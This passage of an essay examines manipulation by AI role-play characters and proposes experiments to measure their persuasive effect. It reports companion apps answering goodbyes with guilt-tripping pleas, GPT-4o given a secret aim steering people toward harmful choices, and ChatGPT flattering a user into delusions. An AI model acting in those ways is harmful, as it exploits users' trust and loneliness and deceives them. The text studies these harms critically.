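| Marta recommends tablets | Yes, the payment is secret | Partly, through affection | Yes, an advertisement passes for a friend's advice | Yes, if the user is lonely or desperate for sleep |
| Marta pleads | No | Yes | Yes, the guilt is towards someone who doesn't exist | Yes |
| The company steers the plot | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the story misrepresents real consumption rooms | Not necessarily |

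Although Viktor tells the most lies, he does the least wrong, because the user has agreed to this sort of thing and the lies have no consequences outside the story. But a character's lie can have such consequences. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes a Character.ai chatbot that posed as a therapist during tests by two consumer groups and promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me." A therapist in a story would say the same, but the user's secrets are real and the company keeps the chat.

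The accounts disagree about the other cases. The plea is manipulative on three of them, but not if manipulation has to be hidden. The steering of the plot is clearly hidden, but it may not exploit anyone's weakness.

Thinking about consent helps more than choosing a single account of manipulation. People who start a story agree to let it move and even mislead them for the sake of the story, but not for every other purpose it might serve. For example, a reader can agree to let an author conceal the murderer without agreeing to let a drug company choose which medicine the detective takes.

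Novelists have always had purposes besides telling a story. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to turn readers against slavery, and few people today would call it manipulative. Her name was on the cover, and all her readers had the same text, so critics could answer it in public. But when a company steers the plot, only the user sees that version of the story, and the user doesn't know that the company has taken a side.

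Telling users who wants what would therefore remove much of the objection to the steered plot and the tablets. It would do little about the plea, which the user can already see. The plea is wrong because Marta works against a decision the user has just made. Even if her distress is part of a game, as the make-believe account of chatbots holds, the user really does lose sleep.

### When a character asks the user to stay

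There is good evidence on the plea to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 12 to 23 per cent contained a goodbye, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

The researchers then had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. They judged 59 per cent of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across these five apps. They found no manipulative replies on the sixth, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing.

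The figures for apps with many characters are hard to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of these may be possessive by design. If a vampire character refuses to let a visitor leave the castle, that may be the story the user wanted. This defense is weaker for Replika, which offers a single supportive companion.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 Americans chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people only read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

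| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

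All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, and enjoyment didn't explain any of the increase. People told there was "one more thing" stayed partly out of curiosity. With the other replies, people stayed partly out of anger, and some wrote back to protest. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm.

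The most effective reply was also the safest for the company, because although people who read the "one more thing" exchange recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, they were no more inclined to quit the app. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on attachment.

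These results count against the idea that manipulation must be hidden, since people could see what the chatbot was doing and it still worked. The technique would also be hard to ban in fiction, because "One more thing" is a cliffhanger, which serial writers have used for centuries, although readers can still close a book without seeming rude. The average gain was about 80 seconds, which is trivial for one evening, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test whether it adds up over months or whether people learn to ignore the technique.

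They also don't know whether developers asked for such replies or the models picked them up in training. This seems to matter on the trickery account, because there may be nobody trying to trick the user. But a company that keeps whichever model holds people's attention longest could end up with a pleading Marta without anyone asking for one. It makes more sense to hold the company responsible once it knows how its characters behave.

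### An adviser with a secret aim

The case of the sleeping tablets resembles an experiment on AI advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. Some were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker that needs a costly subscription. People rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

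Three versions of GPT-4o had access to the person's personality scores. The first had instructions to help. The second had a secret aim of steering the person towards a harmful option, with 100 points for a particular one, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good option. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies, such as flattery and false urgency.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful AI | Secret aim | Secret aim and strategies |
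|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The list of strategies made almost no difference to how often people changed their choice. If this holds for fiction, the app's operator could make Marta a saleswoman by adding one line to her instructions. The AI with the list relied more on pleasant feelings, which a likeable character is already good at creating, than on invented information. It tried to create such feelings about the harmful option in 30 per cent of its replies about purchases and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems, but invented information in only 4 and 2 per cent respectively.

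Most people found even the manipulative versions helpful. In the purchase decisions, 13 per cent of people whose AI had a secret aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29 per cent of those whose AI also had the strategies. For emotional problems, the figures were 8 and 10 per cent. More people may have been suspicious, since the researchers didn't ask directly.

The experiment shows that an AI with a bad aim can give persuasive bad advice. It can't show that secrecy made the advice more persuasive, because no group talked to an AI that declared the same aim. No group decided without an AI either, so part of the gap between groups reflects how much the helpful version improved people's choices. The products were unfamiliar and had no brand names, so people had little to rely on except the AI. They also had no money at stake. Someone with a settled opinion on drug policy, or a favourite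 sleeping tablet, would probably be harder to persuade.

### Does writing one's own part protect the user?

A user who plays Jo can answer back, unlike a novel's reader. Jo can ask Marta for evidence, call Viktor a liar or walk out of the pharmacy. If manipulation works by bypassing reason, being able to object in every line seems like good protection.

Self-persuasion may deepen interactive fiction's influence, because people can be moved by arguments they have produced themselves. Research on biased writing assistants suggests that this can happen even when some of the words come from a machine. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced the opinions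 in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with AI suggestions tend to stop searching their own memories for ideas and start judging and developing the AI's ideas. They can reject any suggestion, but the suggestions still influence what they think about.

Users of the As-If Machine who accepted more of its suggested text were no more persuaded than those who accepted less, perhaps because it suggested events and physical details rather than opinions.

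Coming up with the ideas probably protects the user more than typing the words does. A user who writes freely can have Jo raise the objection that bothers them most. If the app instead offers three ready-made lines for Jo, all in favor of the consumption room, the user may persuade themselves with arguments somebody else selected. Many people would probably click on one of the three, as most players did in the AI-written game about public transport. They might also be less suspicious of Jo's lines than of Marta's, since Jo is supposed to be them.

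Self-persuasion isn't manipulation in itself. A good reason to support the room is still a good reason, wherever the user thought of it. Self-persuasion becomes manipulation when someone secretly controls which reasons come up.

### Stories that always agree

A character can also influence people by agreeing with them. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, call this affirmative narration. They compare it with the "yes, and" rule of improvised theatre, in which an actor accepts whatever a partner offers and builds on it. But actors also develop a scene through resistance and tension, while chatbots, according to Roine and colleagues, follow a rule of "yes, and yes", approving of the user at every turn.

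They describe three mechanisms. The chatbot plays an intelligent and reliable character, such as a loyal friend. It draws on masterplots, which are familiar story templates, to give the user a flattering part. These roles can then isolate the user, for example by casting them as a misunderstood hero who can trust only the chatbot.

Their clearest example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent three weeks in May 2025 discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and came to believe he had made a great discovery. When he doubted it because he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT compared him to self-taught geniuses. When he asked for practical uses, it told him his method could break common encryption and he must warn people. Nobody replied to his warnings, so it suggested a security agency was watching him. Each doubt led to a new plot in which he was still the hero. Brooks stopped believing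 the story after asking another chatbot, Google's Gemini, for its opinion.

None of these plots reached an ending. Roine and colleagues think this matters because an ending is when people usually step back and ask what a story was about. Fiction also has customs that keep it apart from real life. A novel has covers, and live role-players have safe words and talk the game over afterwards, partly to prevent "bleed", when a character's feelings spill into the player's own life. A chat with an AI has no such customs, and nobody else has read the same story.

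The evidence is a close reading of a few conversations that went badly, and it doesn't measure how common the pattern is. Brooks now campaigns on the issue and probably chose which parts to publish, and lawyers selected the excerpts in several other cases, as Roine and colleagues acknowledge. Their claim that the purpose is to keep users engaged is an interpretation of the transcripts, not something they could observe in the models' training. Most of the people involved also didn't think of the conversation as role-play, whereas users of a character app at least see a notice that the character is invented.

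An affirming Marta would leave opponents and supporters of the consumption room equally sure of themselves, and perhaps more isolated, without advancing either side's politics. Her influence is best described as exploiting weakness, because it relies on people's wish to matter. A rule against hidden political agendas would not cover it.

### Lawsuits and the sale of Character.ai

Families have made the most serious claims about AI characters. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* refers to several lawsuits in which parents say that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. The best-known case involves Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the app's characters. The claim that the character caused his death is an allegation.

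Character.ai settled several of these lawsuits earlier in 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the allegations are true.

In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims in the Setzer family's case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The company therefore couldn't end the case simply by calling the chats fiction, but the ruling didn't establish that the chats had harmed anyone.

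Character.ai's bankruptcy began on 12 October 2026, according to the Delaware court notice reproduced in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), but the app is still running. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company also cited high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt, so the lawsuits were at most one cause.

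On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the app. The bid is worth over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Neither deal is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both around the end of the month.

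The sale has raised a practical question about consent. The News International reports that 42 state attorneys general have objected to the transfer of chat histories from about 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million of which belong to minors. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company replies that adults' chats will move with the app so that people can keep using it, that no accounts or data of under-18s will go to the buyer, and that the buyer will maintain its privacy standards.

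People wrote those chats for a story or for company, and many confided in the characters. A record of what someone fears and whom they miss would be very useful to a manipulator. There is no evidence that the buyer plans to use the chats that way, but users had no say in who would own them.

### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four conditions hold:

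1. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, again with significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act relaxes its labelling rules for deepfakes in obviously fictional works, but neither ban has an exception for fiction.

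The Act's requirement of significant harm excludes most of what happens in a story, including Viktor's lies. It would also exclude Marta's plea if it took a minute of the user's time, but might not exclude months of pleading with a vulnerable teenager. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that manipulative farewells match the kind of technique the Act describes, which is plausible, but the Act also requires the harm. It would cover the sleeping tablets if they were dangerous. Otherwise they are mainly a matter for advertising law, which generally requires companies to disclose paid promotion.

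The steered plot is the least certain case, because a change of opinion isn't yet a change in behaviour, and it is unclear whether a vote someone wouldn't otherwise have cast counts as significant harm. Separate EU rules, in force since October 2025, require labels on political advertising. They would probably apply to a campaigner who paid the app to promote Marta, but it is less clear whether they cover a company that quietly builds its own opinions into a story.

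American laws on companion chatbots deal mostly with safety and disclosure. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a continuing human relationship. Operators must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. They must also tell users, at the start and at least every three hours of continuous use, that they aren't talking to a human.

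California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for suicidal users and to disclose that the chatbot is artificial whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

The Californian law exempts video game characters that can discuss only the game and can't talk about mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A shopkeeper who sells swords would be exempt, but Marta probably wouldn't be, even inside a game, because a conversation about overdoses can easily turn to mental health. Both states' laws would probably apply to her on a character app where she remembers the user and chats about anything.

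Neither law forbids a character to plead, recommend a product or promote the operator's politics. They protect users mainly by requiring reminders that Marta isn't human, which most users already know. They don't require the app to disclose who decided what she wants.

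## How to measure the persuasive effect

The missing experiment would compare an AI character with a fixed version of the same story, and researchers already have the tools to run it. It would need five groups, or arms, because comparing only two would leave too many possible explanations for the result.

### Five arms

Suppose that a real town is considering a drug consumption room. The researchers settle on one plot, in which Marta finds the stranger and changes her mind, and on five true claims about such rooms. They then randomly assign each participant to one arm:

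- Live character: people play Jo, and a language model writes Marta's lines.
- Yoked transcript: people read a conversation that another participant had with Marta.
- Short story: people read a finished story with the same plot and claims.
- Plain argument: people read a leaflet with the five claims and no Marta.
- Unrelated story: people help a different AI character look for a missing dog.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
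|---|---|
| Live character against short story | Whether the interactive version persuades more overall |
| Live character against transcript | What it adds to take part in a story that fits the user |
| Transcript against short story | Whether improvised dialogue works better or worse than an author's prose |
| Short story against plain argument | What the plot and characters add to the claims |
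| Plain argument against unrelated story | Whether the claims persuade anyone |

The unrelated story shows what people think after the same kind of session without Marta's case. Without this comparison, the results are easy to misread. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a propaganda experiment in which 47 per cent of people agreed with a claim after reading an article that supported it, but so did 24 per cent of those who had read no article. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group chatted with an AI about travel. This control is useful because half of the topics concerned AI, and simply using a chatbot might change someone's views on those.

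*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) shows how much researchers can learn by removing one ingredient at a time. Its two experiments involved 2,193 Americans, most of whom talked with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100, compared with only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. In the second, a single message written for each person had about 79 per cent of the conversation's effect (58 to 101 per cent). If Marta also persuades mainly through facts, researchers would see it in the results of the plain-argument arm.

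### What the yoked reader loses

People in the transcript arm are yoked controls, like the readers of the homelessness story by Steinemann, Iten and colleagues. Each reader sees the same words as the matched player, including any argument that Marta made up on the spot, so better arguments can't be the reason if the player is more persuaded.

But the reader still loses both the choices and the personal fit. If Anna is the player and asks about her cousin, Ben, the reader, can't change the subject, even though he has no such cousin and would rather have asked about discarded needles.

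In a branching story, researchers can separate the effect of choice from the effect of personal fit by offering choices that the program ignores. This wouldn't work in a chat, because Ben would soon notice that Marta's replies didn't match his messages. A sixth arm, in which people read a finished story about their own lives, would test personal fit without choice. A cheaper but partial solution is to give each reader the transcript of a player with a similar starting opinion and similar circumstances.

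Yoking also creates practical problems. Reading a conversation takes less time than having it, so the researchers should record the time spent and set a minimum. Players who strongly dislike Marta may leave early, and if the software saves only finished conversations, readers will get the ones that went well, so the software should give readers the abandoned ones too. The first readers need transcripts before any player has finished, and a pilot study can supply them.

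Unequal dropout can also distort the other comparisons. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1 per cent of people left during the conversation about their conspiracy theory, compared with 0.8 per cent of those who received a single message. The researchers reran the analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, and the effects barely shrank. The same check would suit Marta, whose firmest opponents may be the first to leave.

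*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) varied the partner and the format independently. Participants interacted with a human or a bot, and either chatted live or read paragraphs their partner had written beforehand. This separates the effect of the partner from that of the format, but the paragraphs weren't transcripts of the chats, so the arguments could still differ between formats.

### Many stories instead of one

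Marta may make all five claims to one player and only two to another, along with some that the model has added. The software can hold back the ending until all five have come up, as in the game by Alavi and colleagues. Researchers can measure the additions by having another model list the factual claims in each conversation, as Costello and colleagues did. Their standard conversations contained about 26 claims on average, so a leaflet with five would be a weak comparison for a character who improvises freely.

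The fixed versions need variety too. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested their co-writing system against a single vignette on each topic, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the choice of vignette. Alavi and colleagues generated twenty essays and gave each reader one at random. Researchers who used twenty short stories by good writers could estimate how much the result depends on the story, and a single dull one couldn't determine the outcome. For the same reason, they should repeat the live arm with more than one language model.

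### Questionnaires for players and readers

In *The Transportation Scale*, Appel, Gnambs and colleagues (2015) cut Green and Brock's 15 statements about transportation to six after analysing the answers of 179 readers. They kept statements that reflected general absorption well, including two about how vividly readers could picture named characters. They dropped "The events in the narrative are relevant to my everyday life", among others, because answers to it were almost unrelated to answers to the other statements. Absorption and psychological closeness therefore need separate questions.

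Researchers wrote these statements, and similar ones about characters, for readers and viewers. The sample items in the next table come from the short transportation scale and from a set of scales that Möri, Mangold and Fahr (2026) used for television and film characters in *Enriching research of parasocial experiences through better measurement of parasocial processing (PSP)*.

| Concept | Sample item, with Marta's name added | Difficulty with a live character |
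|---|---|---|
| Transportation | "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended" | The player helps to decide the ending |
| Identification | "At key moments, I felt I knew exactly what Marta was going through" | The player may identify with Jo instead |
| Parasocial relationship | "I think Marta could be a friend of mine" | The player may be thinking of the AI, not of Marta |
| Parasocial interaction | Marta "reacted to what I said or did" | This is simply true |

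On the last scale, viewers of ordinary media averaged about 1.5 out of 5, since few people believe a television character can hear them. A high score from Marta's players would show only that they understood how a chat works. It would be better to ask them whether she seemed to care about what they said.

Ashkinaze and colleagues had to adapt the transportation scale for people who were writing their own stories. They changed "reading" to "writing" and "ended" to "progressed", and left out the two statements about characters because the stories had no shared cast. The Marta experiment can include both statements. The scale's wording should be the same in every arm, for example "I was mentally involved in the story while it was going on".

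Players and readers may interpret the same statement differently. Someone who has just played Jo may agree that they could picture themselves in the scene merely because they had a part in it. Appel and colleagues checked whether their six statements worked the same way for two different stories. Researchers would need to do the same check for players and readers before comparing their scores.

Some of the scales also overlap heavily. In one study of about 500 people, Möri and colleagues found that a measure of sharing a character's feelings correlated 0.91 with identification and 0.86 with the parasocial relationship scale. When questionnaires rank people in nearly the same order, researchers cannot reliably tell which concept explains the persuasion, whatever analysis they use. They would do better to run experiments that vary the viewpoint or the character's friendliness.

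Physical measurements, such as heart rate, avoid the problem of wording but are hard to interpret. Green and Appel warn that transportation involves several processes at once, and that a single brain region takes part in many. A player's heart may also race because they are typing quickly.

Researchers can measure counterarguing by thought-listing. Straight after the story, people write down whatever went through their minds, one thought per box. Coders who don't know which arm a person was in then count the objections to the consumption room. "Who would pay for it?" counts, but "Marta talks too much" doesn't, because it is a complaint about the story. Players may already have raised their objections with Marta and might not repeat them in the boxes, so the coders should count the objections made in the conversation separately.

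In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people whose belief had fallen to explain what had persuaded them, and asked the others why they weren't persuaded. These explanations are useful, but people may invent a reason to fit the rating they have just given. Asking people to list their thoughts before the final rating avoids some of this, but it may make them think harder about the issue than they otherwise would.

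### Why a mediation analysis can't settle the mechanism

Once they have these scores, researchers usually run a mediation analysis, which can go wrong. Suppose talking to Marta raises transportation by 0.4 SD and support for the consumption room by 0.2 SD, but transportation doesn't affect anyone's opinion. Some people are easy to please and rate both the story and the room highly, so each extra SD of transportation goes with 0.3 SD more support.

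The analysis multiplies 0.4 by 0.3 and attributes 0.12 SD, or 60 per cent of the effect, to transportation, when the true figure is zero. Randomly assigning people to the arms doesn't prevent this error, because it doesn't randomize how absorbed they become.

When Steinemann and colleagues tested a story about homelessness, participants who identified more with the parent in the story gave less to charity, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The participants who had been through something similar, about 23 per cent, identified more with the parent and donated less, perhaps because they needed the money. Once the analysis took this into account, the link between identification and donations was no longer reliable. The researchers had happened to ask about such experiences, but there could always be another factor they hadn't thought to ask about.

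Timing is also a problem if people report absorption and opinion in the same questionnaire, because those who have come to agree with Marta may remember the story as more gripping. Asking about absorption earlier would fix the order but wouldn't rule out hidden factors. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to erase the effect through closeness. It would need to create a correlation of about 0.4 between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes in the science experiment, and about 0.6 in the satellite one. A weak hidden factor is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, but a strong one still could.

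Researchers learn more if they change the mediator themselves. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) proposes a design with three randomly assigned groups. In the first group, researchers randomly vary both the treatment and the mediator and measure the outcome. In the other two, they randomly vary only the treatment, then measure the mediator in one group and the outcome in the other. No participant reports both the mediator and the outcome, so answering one question can't affect the answer to the other.

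The method assumes that a mediator works the same way whether researchers impose it or it arises naturally. This is reasonable for a piece of information, such as whether Marta mentions the cost of the room. Absorption is harder because researchers can't set it directly. For such cases, *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) suggests an encouragement design, in which researchers randomly assign something that influences the mediator. For example, half of the players might wait twelve seconds for each of Marta's replies while the others wait two.

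A slow Marta may also annoy people, which could reduce agreement even if absorption plays no part. The researchers would need several ways to reduce absorption, such as delays, a distracting task and a duller setting, each with different side effects. If agreement falls roughly in proportion to absorption each time, absorption becomes the most likely cause. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) argues that some obstacles to identifying a mediator remain even in experiments, and Rohrer and colleagues (2022) think that a single study can rarely give a satisfying answer about a process.

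### How many people it takes

Most existing experiments on interactive stories are too small to detect the differences that matter. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference in SDs. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 per cent power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five.

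| True difference | On the 100-point scale | People per arm | People in five arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 SD | 4.6 points | 300 | 1,500 |
| 0.16 SD | 3.2 points | 610 | 3,050 |
| 0.10 SD | 2 points | 1,570 | 7,850 |

Halving the difference a study is meant to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned their study to detect the difference in the top row. The middle row matches the effect they found on science funding, which 300 people per arm would usually be too few to detect. The bottom row is a realistic target for Marta, since the experiments on branching stories suggest an advantage of between 0 and 0.2 SD.

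Some participants will also give unusable answers. Steinemann and colleagues excluded 220 of the 854 people who finished their study, for reasons such as rushing or taking part twice. At that rate, an experiment that needs 1,570 people per arm should recruit about 2,100 per arm.

Asking participants for their opinions before the story as well as after it can reduce the sample needed. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample by about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), to around 800 per arm. The earlier question might reveal what the study is about, so researchers should ask it several days before the story, among questions on other local issues.

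Tests of mechanism also need around 1,500 people in each group. If a slow Marta lowered transportation by 0.4 SD, beliefs would change by only about 0.10 SD, judging by the correlation that van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues found.

Finding no difference is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only losses of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect. Their results show that several ingredients were not essential, but removing one could still have reduced the effect by a few points. Before starting, the Marta researchers should state the smallest difference they would care about and publish which comparison is the main one.

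### Behaviour, time and free choice

Some of the outcome measures should require participants to give up money or time, since a rating requires neither. Participants could divide a bonus between themselves and a charity that helps drug users, or spend ten unpaid minutes writing to the council. Steinemann and colleagues told people about their reward in advance so that they would treat the money as their own when deciding how much to donate. Opponents of the room may also want to act, so they should have an equally easy way to support their side.

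Studies that measure behaviour need a comparison group as much as studies that measure opinion. In *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* (Correa, Stone and colleagues, 2015), 17 of 49 people donated after watching a filmed story about injustice. Everyone saw some version of the story, so the study can't show how many would have donated without it.

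Follow-ups a week and two months later would show how much of the effect lasts. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, so some participants should skip the first questionnaire and give their opinion only at the follow-up. The follow-up should also test what people remember. In the study by Alavi and colleagues, players of the AI-written game felt they had learned less than the essay readers did, yet scored slightly higher on a quiz the next day.

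To account for Marta's appeal, researchers could offer free access to a random half of a large group and later survey everyone, whether or not they played. An experiment that makes everybody play can't measure that appeal. If 30 per cent of those offered access play, and playing shifts their views by an average of 4 points, the two halves will differ by an average of 1.2 points. Dividing 1.2 by 0.30 recovers the 4-point effect on players, provided the offer itself changes nobody's mind. Detecting a 1.2-point difference, equal to 0.06 SD, takes about 4,400 people in each half.

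### Guessing the purpose, and telling people afterwards

Participants who guess what the researchers hope to find may answer to please them, which psychologists call a demand effect. The arms with Marta are especially vulnerable because participants can easily identify the topic after an hour about an overdose. A separate survey team could ask the follow-up questions without mentioning the story. The researchers could also tell a randomly chosen group that they expect the story to make people less favourable. If that statement alone shifts the answers, part of the original effect comes from participants trying to please the researchers.

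Finally, the researchers debrief participants by explaining the purpose of the study and correcting any false impressions. Explaining everything on the first day would change what is measured at the follow-up, but waiting could leave people with mistaken beliefs for two months. One compromise is to correct false claims immediately and reveal the comparison between the arms at the end.

The transcripts also raise a privacy problem, because players may tell Marta about a real cousin. Researchers must tell players before they start that a stranger may read the conversation, and must remove names and other identifying details before passing it on. The warning may make players more guarded than they would be at home, but researchers can't avoid this without deceiving them.

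### Testing for manipulation

The accounts of manipulation suggest adding three tests to the five arms: whether users notice the character's aim, whether they accept the influence once they know about it, and whether they become worse at telling true from false.

Researchers can test whether players notice Marta's agenda by asking what she wanted them to think, starting with an open question so as not to plant the idea. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), for example, 24 people said in interviews which strategies they had noticed a chatbot using and whether they thought it was picking up non-verbal information. Some people will suspect any chatbot, so the experiment also needs a version of Marta with no agenda. If 60 per cent of players detect an agenda in the campaigning Marta and 40 per cent in the neutral one, the real detection rate is closer to 20 per cent than to 60.

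Noticing a persuasive aim may not help people resist it, so a warning is the stronger test. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly gave some people a general warning before they talked to a persuasive AI. In one of its experiments, others also learned the AI's specific motives. If Marta's influence disappeared once people knew who had instructed her and why, her influence would have depended on concealment.

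An AI can also persuade people after its aim has been disclosed. When Costello and colleagues told people that the AI would try to change their minds, belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, not reliably less than the usual 10.9. A good warning for Marta's users would reduce the effect of her bad arguments but not her good ones. If it reduced both equally, it might only have made people distrust AI.

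To test acceptance, researchers show people Marta's instructions and how far their opinions have moved, then ask whether they are content with that. People can then revise their stated opinions. Another group gets the same chance without seeing the instructions, since some people will revise anyway. The weakness of this test is that successful persuasion makes people approve of the result. Someone who now supports the room may be grateful to Marta because she persuaded them. It would help to ask people who haven't played whether they would agree to such a story.

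The accuracy test needs statements already known to be true or false. Suppose people read a set of favourable statements about consumption rooms and rate how likely each one is to be true, from 0 to 100. Half of the statements are false, and Marta never mentions those.

| Average rating | Before the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| True favourable statements | 60 | 75 |
| False favourable statements | 40 | 65 |
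| Difference | 20 | 10 |

These invented players believe more true things than before, but they are only half as good at telling true from false, because they have learned to believe favourable claims about the room whether or not they are true. Testing them on a similar set of unfavourable statements would show whether a one-sided story had also made them reject real drawbacks. A quiz can't settle questions of value, such as how much a town should weigh a saved life against a frightened neighbour.

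### Simulated users and companies' own tests

An experiment with thousands of people is expensive, so developers often have one AI model try to persuade another that plays a person. The results depend heavily on how they build that person. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) had DeepSeek write persuasive messages to simulated people from four collections. When DeepSeek used the simplest method and also played the listener, it succeeded 99 per cent of the time on one collection and 20 per cent on another, whose characters had detailed life histories and reasons for their views. When a different model was both listener and judge, success on the second collection fell to 5 per cent. The collections also had different tasks and definitions of success, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, which is another reason not to read them as predictions about people.

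The ranking of methods was steadier, and on the collection with detailed histories, the same method came first with all three listener models. Simulated users may therefore help researchers choose between two drafts of Marta, and they can find conversations in which she forgets a claim or falls out of character. They can't show whether a real person would be bored, grow fond of her or come back the next evening.

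Researchers have to compare a simulation directly with people to find out how far it can replace them. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) does this with people who repeatedly reported their beliefs during a conversation with a persuasive AI. This is stricter than comparing final opinions, because the simulated beliefs also have to change when people's beliefs do. But asking readers for their opinion every few minutes would spoil most stories, so a simulation that passes this test might still fail with fiction.

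Companies' own tests have similar limits. OpenAI's December 2024 report on its o1 model describes several persuasion tests. In one, people rated the model's arguments alongside human replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. In another, the model played a con artist trying to get money from a second AI. Raters can find an argument persuasive without changing their own minds, and the second AI had no real money to lose. These tests can show whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one, but not how much a character on an app influences its users.

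Companies also decide which risks to test for. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its safety framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

The company that runs a character app could study persuasion much better than its published tests suggest. It knows which users return each evening, and it could randomly assign consenting users a Marta who supports the room, one who opposes it or one who never mentions it, then survey them months later. An outside team would have to hold the data and publish the results whatever they were, because the company has an obvious interest in finding that its characters are harmless.
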